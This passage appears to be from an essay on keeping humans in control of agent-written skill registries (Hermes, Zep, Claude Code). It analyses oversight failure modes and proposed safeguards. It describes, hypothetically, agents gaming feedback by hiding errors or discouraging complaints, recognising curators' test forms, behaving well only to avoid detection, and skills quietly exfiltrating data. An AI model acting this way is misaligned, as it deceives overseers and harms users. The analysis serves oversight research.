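| Agents draft tools on request | Choose and admit them | It holds, but an agent trained on approval has reason to polish its drafts |
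| Agents propose tools unasked | Admit them, perhaps in batches | It weakens, because agents decide what to propose and people may not read it |
| Automatic checks admit tools by default | Set the rules and remove bad tools | It fails, because agents can change what later tasks load |
| Developers train agents on later results | Choose which results count | Agents now have a reason to prepare for later tasks |

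The third and fourth stages can be hard to tell apart in practice. With the Hermes gate on, a user can approve all waiting changes with a single command. On messaging apps, Hermes shows a shortened version of each change, so a user may approve it after seeing only part of it. Approving changes in these ways still counts as human curation, but the person contributes very little.

The safety argument fails at the fourth stage because it relies on people controlling what passes between tasks. The agent may still have no incentive to prepare for later tasks, but automatic admission would let the results of low-effort habits, such as leaving helpful notes, build up in the registry.

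Zep's ranking of skills shows how later results can then take the place of a person's forecast. The service gives each skill a search weight

$$w = \frac{k\,\frac{n}{n+1} + s}{k + t},$$

where $n$ is the number of separate successful attempts behind the skill, $t$ is the number of later uses with an independently confirmed outcome, and $s$ is how many of those succeeded. The constant $k$ sets how much the original evidence counts. With $k = 4$, an invented value, a skill drawn from one attempt starts at 0.5. Three failures lower it to $2/7$, or about 0.29, and three successes raise it to $5/7$, or about 0.71.

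A bad skill therefore has to fail on real work before its rank falls. A script that filled in forms correctly but also sent copies of them elsewhere would rise in rank. Zep does not train the model on these outcomes, so the ranking selects skills without giving the agent a new motive. The last stage begins when a developer trains a model on such outcomes, as SkillOS did with its model that edits a registry.

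A company that stops curating its tools would find it hard to start again. If it admits 10 skills a day through automatic checks, it will have 2,500 unread skills in use after 250 working days. Reading them at half an hour each would take 1,250 hours. The company could remove them all instead, but its agents would immediately become worse at their jobs.

### Gamed feedback and longer horizons

Competitive pressure can also lengthen the agent's horizon while people still control the registry. Alignment researchers have discussed online how this might happen even if no one wants a far-sighted agent.

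A developer who wants an agent to write good code could have people read the code and judge the agent's reasons, but they usually learn more by running it. The developer therefore rewards the agent for results in the first hour of use, like low memory consumption and few complaints. The agent may then learn to get good measurements by bad means, such as hiding errors or discouraging users from reporting them.

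Some weeks later the developer discovers the tampering, labels those cases as failures and adds them to the training data. The agent may then learn not to tamper with the measurements, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of tampering that people later discover. In the second case, the agent takes account of events weeks after its task, although the developer only wanted an hour's good work. Each further round of correction can extend how far ahead the agent looks.

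Selection could have the same effect without retraining on the failures. Suppose 95 of 100 candidate agents care only about the present task, and all 95 tamper when it is easy. The other 5 have long-term aims and behave well to avoid being caught. A developer who discards every agent caught tampering keeps those 5.

Sceptics reply that tampering hurts a company much as a dishonest employee does, so the company will take precautions even if they cost something. They also doubt that agents would manage to hide it from managers. But noticing it may not help. If a fault is common enough to hurt profits, a developer can probably train away its visible signs within days. Finding out what the agent has actually learned could take much longer, and competition makes the quick repair tempting.

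The same could happen if a form-filling script recognised the curators' sample forms and the trick was discovered a month later, when real forms were rejected. If the developer then lowered the agent's reward for that script, approval would depend on results a month away, which is the outcome-based reward that MONA was designed to avoid.

The curators' safer choice is to withdraw the script, change the sample forms and tell reviewers what to look for, while keeping the month-old results out of the agent's training. The agent may then learn more slowly, and a competitor who trains on everything may pull ahead for a while. Human write access doesn't prevent training on delayed results, so a developer who wants to keep agents short-horizon has to control the training data as well as the registry.

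### What could keep people in charge of the registry

Customer requirements have the firmest basis, because products already support them. In Zep's manual mode, only a person who has logged in can grant approval. A program's access key is not enough, since an agent might hold one. Sharing a skill between the separate stores that Zep keeps for different agents also requires a person's decision, even where admission is automatic.

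Zep's list of threats shows why customers might insist on a human check. Chalef and colleagues rely on scanners and other automatic checks to catch leaked data and planted instructions. For skills that direct an agent to change data, send messages or move money, they point out that Zep doesn't run skills itself and that customers can require human approval for chosen tools. So even a service built around automatic admission relies on people for some of the most dangerous cases.

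Administrators can also restrict Claude Code's skills to those that come in plugins, which are installable packages of extensions. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the organisation's settings override those of users and projects, except in a few cases where a stricter local value still applies. On claude.ai, Anthropic also applies administrators' lists of allowed and blocked plugin marketplaces.

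These controls restrict where a skill comes from but don't ensure that a person has read it. An organisation that wants curation also has to add its own approval process and handle auto memory separately. In Hermes, it also has to make shared skill folders read-only, because the agent can otherwise edit them.

Anthropic published the skill format as an open standard in December 2025 and donated it in October 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The standard specifies how to package and load a skill, but not how to verify, version or govern one. Zep keeps the evidence and version history in its own database, and an agent receives a plain skill file without the markers that link each step to its evidence.

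One proposal is to extend the format with a checksum and a signed record of who approved each version, and have harnesses refuse anything unsigned. This would help customers compare products, since "human-approved" would mean the same thing everywhere, but a signature can't show that the person read the skill.

Audits could partly fill that gap. Zep already records every decision to verify, admit or share a skill. An outside auditor could use such records to look for people who approve hundreds of skills in a minute. Regular outside audits of this kind are also still a proposal.

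Liability rules would change the developer's share of the harm. In the example above, if that share rose from 40 to 70 per cent, dropping approval would cost the developer $105,000 for a gain of $100,000. A rule could also reduce the share for developers who can show that a competent person approved the skill. That would reward real review, but it might equally reward a quick signature, so it would need audits to work. These rules are suggestions and do not describe current law.

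Making review easier requires the least agreement among competitors. Zep shows reviewers the evidence for each step of a skill, which should save them from reconstructing how the agent arrived at it. The tests in skill-creator may also help, since Anthropic has noticed that most skill authors are subject experts, not engineers. Skill-creator also suggests better descriptions, which made Claude's choice of skills more reliable for 5 of the 6 public ones Anthropic tried.

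Anthropic expects that a plain description of what a skill should do may eventually be enough, with the model working out the procedure itself. The registry could then store just a few sentences that a person can check in a minute, and an agent would write the form-filling script afresh for each form and discard it afterwards. Writing a script for a single form makes no sense while it takes 40 minutes and saves 4, but even a strictly myopic agent will do it once it takes less than 4 minutes. Better models may therefore reduce the pressure for agent-written registries, at least for tools that are quick to write. Knowledge that takes many attempts to discover would still be worth keeping, and someone would still have to decide whether to admit it to the registry.
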